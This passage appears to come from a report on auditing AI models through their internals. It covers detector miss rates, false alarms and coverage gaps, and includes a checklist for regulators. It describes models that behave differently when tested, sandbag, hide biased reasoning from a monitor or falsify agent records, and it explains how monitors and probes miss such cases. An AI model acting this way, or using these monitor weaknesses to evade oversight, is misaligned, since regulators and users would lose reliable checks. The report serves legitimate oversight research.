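| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, for all models | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, with tamper-evident records and checks on the hardware | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

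White-box access first appears at AAL-3, along with "comprehensive interpretability research", but that level also requires continuous monitoring, records of all major training runs and authority to examine any part of the company. An auditor therefore needs more than activations to reach AAL-3. Even an excellent audit of one model's internals could provide no information about a second model that the company runs for its own staff.

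For now, an audit of internals can contribute to an AAL-2 audit. Brundage and colleagues already expect auditors at that level to use internals when investigating sandbagging. How much it contributes depends on the type of finding. The finding that Model B depends on signs of a test is a narrow positive claim about one checkpoint, and the auditor can support it with steering, controls and changes to the prompt. That evidence could justify something close to reasonable assurance for that claim.

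A clean result can support limited assurance at most, and only if the auditor has measured the method's miss rate. Without that measurement, the regulator can't tell whether the assurance is meaningful. Verma and colleagues list the lack of standardised tools and metrics as an obstacle to AI auditing, and the lack of agreed miss rates is a good example.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the auditor examines 300 of the retrained model's refusals and detects none that depends on signs of a test. All the figures in this calculation are illustrative. If the method would detect a problem in a share *q* of such transcripts, the chance of detecting none in 300 is

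(1 − *q*)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5 percent when *q* is about 1 percent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the detectable share is no more than about 1 percent. If the method never misses, that is also the upper bound on the share affected. If it misses some cases, the bound becomes

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (number of transcripts × (1 − miss rate))

| Miss rate per affected transcript | Upper bound after 300 clean transcripts |
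|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 99% |

The clean result rules out almost nothing if the miss rate is 99 percent. At a miss rate of 50 percent, the auditor would need about 6,000 clean transcripts to lower the bound to 0.1 percent.

A bound that falls just inside the regulator's limit may still be too weak. ISAE 3000 gives an example in which the criteria permit a 10 percent error rate, a test finds 9 percent, and the auditor may still need to do more work.

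The bound applies only to the kind of transcript the auditor sampled. If all 300 were short requests in English, it doesn't cover a request that reaches the model in the middle of a two-hour task. It also does little to rule out rare triggers. A model that misbehaves on one request in a million will almost certainly pass a random sample of 300, and a criminal who learns what triggers the misbehavior can cause it every time.

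### Where the miss rate comes from

An auditor can't count the faults they miss in a commercial model, because a transcript with a missed fault looks the same to them as a clean one. The count must come from planted cases where somebody knows the answer, such as those in the proficiency test. The test's organisers score auditors by the number of models they get wrong, but the calculation above needs the share of affected transcripts they miss, so the organisers should record both.

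The formula also assumes that each affected transcript gives the method an independent chance of detection. A method that cannot detect a certain kind of state will miss it 300 times out of 300, whatever its average detection rate on planted cases.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind explain why planted cases may be a poor guide to the deception that overseers fear most. They borrow a scale from research on animals that runs from instinct to strategy. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. A detector that catches this model may fail on one that works out what its testers believe and acts accordingly. The researchers think the field lacks examples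 of strategic deception that anyone can label with confidence.

In one case, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might have been concealing its reason from the monitor, or it might just have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Until someone determines which, a detector that doesn't flag this model could be counted as either wrong or right.

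Smith and colleagues still consider planted models promising, but they object that finding out what a planted model believes or intends is about as hard as for any other model. The bank's regulator can avoid part of this problem because it cares whether refusals depend on signs of a test and can leave open whether the model means to deceive anyone. An auditor can plant that dependence and confirm it by changing the prompt. A court asking about intent cannot avoid the problem this way.

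Miss rates vary even among known kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes trained with a standard set of prompts did poorly across varied deception datasets. Goyal and colleagues cite a benchmark, Liars' Bench, on which existing detectors consistently failed on some kinds of lie, especially those that could not be identified from the transcript alone. An auditor should therefore report a separate miss rate for each kind of planted case, and the overseer should use the highest rate among the kinds that resemble the risk in question.

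### How many flags are true

An auditor can lower the miss rate by flagging weaker signals, but will then flag more innocent transcripts. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed records of AI agents' work through a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe on the activations to detect falsification. The probe scored 0.979 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the threshold set to flag 2 percent of innocent turns, it caught 56.8 percent of the records that contained falsification. At 1 percent, it caught only 18.9 percent. An overseer could not work out these catch rates from the 0.979 score alone. If the corresponding miss rates applied to the regulator's 300 clean transcripts, moving from the 2 percent threshold to the 1 percent threshold would raise the upper bound from about 1.8 to 5.3 percent.

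Those false-alarm rates are per turn, and an agent's record may have many turns. If errors were independent, a rate of 2 percent per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about a third of innocent records with 20 turns.

The same thing happens with readings. Suppose the auditor reads 50 tokens per transcript and the verbalizer wrongly mentions a test at one token in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the share of clean transcripts flagged is

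1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9%

A flag is more likely to be true when the fault is more common. The next table, also illustrative, assumes 10,000 transcripts and a method that catches half of the affected ones.

| Share of transcripts affected | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 439 | 53% |
| 1% | 50 | 483 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 487 | 1% |

If 1 percent of transcripts are affected, more than nine in ten flags are false. A board that treated each flag as an incident would spend most of its time on false alarms, and might then ignore the next true flag.

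The auditor could require two suspicious readings before flagging a transcript. If errors were independent, the false flags in the middle row would fall from 483 to about 12. If the rule also reduced the share of affected transcripts that the audit catches from 50 to 30 percent, about seven in ten flags would be correct. But the upper bound after 300 clean transcripts would rise from 2 to 3.3 percent. A verbalizer's mistakes also tend to recur within a transcript, so false flags would fall by less than this calculation suggests. The auditor should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on whole clean transcripts instead of calculating it from single tokens.

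At a false-alarm rate of 4.9 percent, 300 clean transcripts should produce about 15 flags. If the auditor reports no detections, it probably investigated about 15 flags and dismissed them all. Each dismissal could be a mistake, so the miss rate has to include mistakes made in the follow-up as well as in the first reading. If the report doesn't mention any flags, the overseer should ask what happened to them.

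### What the audit left unread

The 80-layer model from the beginning of this report computes 12 million activations when it processes 300 transcripts of 500 tokens each. An auditor who reads 50 tokens per transcript at one layer has read 15,000 of them, or one in 800. This ratio exaggerates how much the auditor misses, because each layer passes on most of what it received and attention copies information between tokens. But some information appears in few places. The secret words that Torrielli and colleagues looked for appeared in readings at no more than 27 percent of tokens, so an auditor who read one random token per transcript would have missed the word at least 73 percent of the time.

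Even an activation the auditor has read may contain information that its description leaves out. A natural language autoencoder with a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.7 misses 30 percent of the variation between activations. That 30 percent could be noise, or it could include the pattern the auditor is looking for. If the model's recognition that it was being tested accounted for 1 percent of the variation, the descriptions could omit it, along with 29 other patterns of the same size, and the FVE would still be 0.7.

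An overseer may also learn little from the 70 percent that wasn't already in the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description of the activation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A verbalizer could therefore get much of its score by repeating recent words.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a good reconstruction is evidence that an account is true. It used an autoencoder's own reconstructor to measure which of two accounts fitted an activation better. The verbalizer's account beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat a fluent account that differed in one false claim only 60.2 percent of the time, which is compatible with guessing because there were only 35 such comparisons. The test covered a single autoencoder and only claims that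 could be checked against the transcript, which should be the easiest kind.

The audit's largest gap may lie outside the model it examined. Brundage and colleagues describe "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. For example, the bank's developer might send requests to a cheaper, unaudited model at busy times. They also warn of configuration drift, in which a new tool, filter or system prompt changes how a product behaves while the model stays the same, so a report that found no problems in the model's activations in March may not describe the product customers use in May.

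### A checklist for the overseer

An overseer can accept a report for the stated decision, limit it to a narrower one, or reject it. The report is fit to accept if nothing in the two right-hand columns below applies to it.

| What to check | Limit the report if | Reject it if |
|---|---|---|
| The question | It answers a narrower question than the decision requires | It answers a different question |
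| The auditor | A disclosed tie affects part of the work | The developer controlled the conclusions, or nobody has tested the auditor's method |
| The model | The settings around the model have changed | Nobody can show that the audited model is the deployed one |
| Positive findings | Some rival explanations remain | They rest on readings alone |
| Clean results | The upper bound exceeds the tolerable risk | The report gives no miss rate |
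| Flags | Some remain unexplained | The report doesn't say how many there were |
| Coverage | Important layers, tokens or situations went unread | The sample excludes the situations the decision concerns |
| Refused access | Other procedures only partly filled the gap | The refusal prevented the main test |

A developer can refuse a procedure without weakening the audit. Under ISAE 3000, being unable to carry out one procedure is not a scope limitation if another provides enough evidence. If a developer forbids steering, for example, the auditor may be able to answer the same question by changing the prompt. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a more serious gap. The investigators could not query the main model and, as Goyal and colleagues point out, were confined to seven questions agreed in advance. The investigators' report could support conclusions on those questions, but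 not a general statement about the model's safety.

A regulator can reject a report as evidence that a model is safe and still act on its findings. For example, if an auditor whose miss rate has not been measured sees the model make a forbidden transfer, the regulator should still act on that transfer.

### The checklist applied to the retrained model

Suppose the bank now wants the retrained model to handle payments without a human check. Before seeing the report, the regulator decides that no more than 0.1 percent of fraudulent requests may succeed.

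The auditor draws 300 requests at random from fraud attempts the bank recorded last year and replays them to the model, which refuses all 300. These refusals alone show that the model would carry out at most about 1 percent of such requests, unless it refused because it recognised the replay as a test. To check that, the auditor takes NLA readings from one layer at 50 tokens per transcript. Of the 17 transcripts flagged, the auditor investigates 12 by steering, finds no dependence on signs of a test, and dismisses the other five because the readings look implausible. On planted models, the whole procedure missed half of the affected transcripts. The auditor concludes in the report that "the model no longer treats tests differently from real requests."

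The regulator works through the checklist.

The audit's conclusion is stronger than its evidence supports. Even if all 17 flags are false, up to 2 percent of refusals could still depend on signs of a test, which is 20 times the regulator's limit. At the same miss rate, a sample of 6,000 requests would be large enough to check against that limit.

The number of flags, 17, is close to the 15 false alarms that a clean model should produce, which is reassuring. But the auditor dismissed five of the flags without a test, and if those five were real, they would amount to 1.7 percent of the sample. The auditor has to test them before anyone can call the result clean.

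*Model and settings.* The hash of the weights matches that of the audited model. However, since the audit, the bank has allowed the agent to read customers' emails, which gives fraudsters a new way to reach it. The auditor should repeat part of the work with email access switched on.

The audit covers real and varied requests, which is a strength. Its readings come from only one layer, so the auditor should also try other layers on a subset of the requests.

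The developer withheld its training data, so the auditor can't check whether it retrained the model on familiar test questions. The bank's fraud records largely make up for this, because the developer had never seen them.

The report does not support letting the agent make payments unsupervised, so the regulator should approve only a more limited use. It could let the agent prepare payments while a member of staff approves each one, and use that period to collect the larger sample.

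### Whether to use internals in high-stakes decisions now

Some people would use evidence from internals now to supplement behavioural tests, as developers already do. For example, Bazzani and Mossing report that while Claude Opus 4.8 was in training, NLA readings turned up cases in which it seemed to be thinking about how a grader would judge it, although the prompt had not mentioned grading and the model's output did not acknowledge this. Probes can also catch things that other monitors miss. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes for falsehood with a monitor running on the large model Kimi K3, the agents' self-monitoring and the agents' own reports. In both settings tested, at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the misconduct began than any of the other three methods did.

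Others would keep such evidence out of high-stakes decisions until miss rates are known. Their best argument, from Smith and colleagues, is that nobody can yet measure the miss rate for strategic deception, where behavioural tests are weakest. A regulator under pressure to approve a model may also treat a clean probe result as clearance, despite any caveats. Yoo's auditing model misused internal evidence even when given the policy passage, and a hurried reader might do the same.

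It is reasonable to demand known miss rates, but behavioural tests lack them too. No one knows how often 200 scripted requests fail to expose a hidden condition, yet regulators rely on such tests. An overseer who excluded evidence from internals for this reason alone would be left with a method that has the same defect. Behavioural tests do have one advantage, since a forbidden transfer is itself the harm and needs no interpretation.

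It seems best to treat the discovery of a fault differently from a clean result. If a reading leads the auditor to a fault, and steering or a changed prompt confirms it, the regulator can act without knowing the miss rate, because the fault exists however many others the method missed. The reliability of a clean result, however, depends entirely on the miss rate. Until auditors have measured that rate on cases like the one at issue, a clean reading should not replace any behavioural test or justify removing a safeguard, such as having a member of staff approve each payment.
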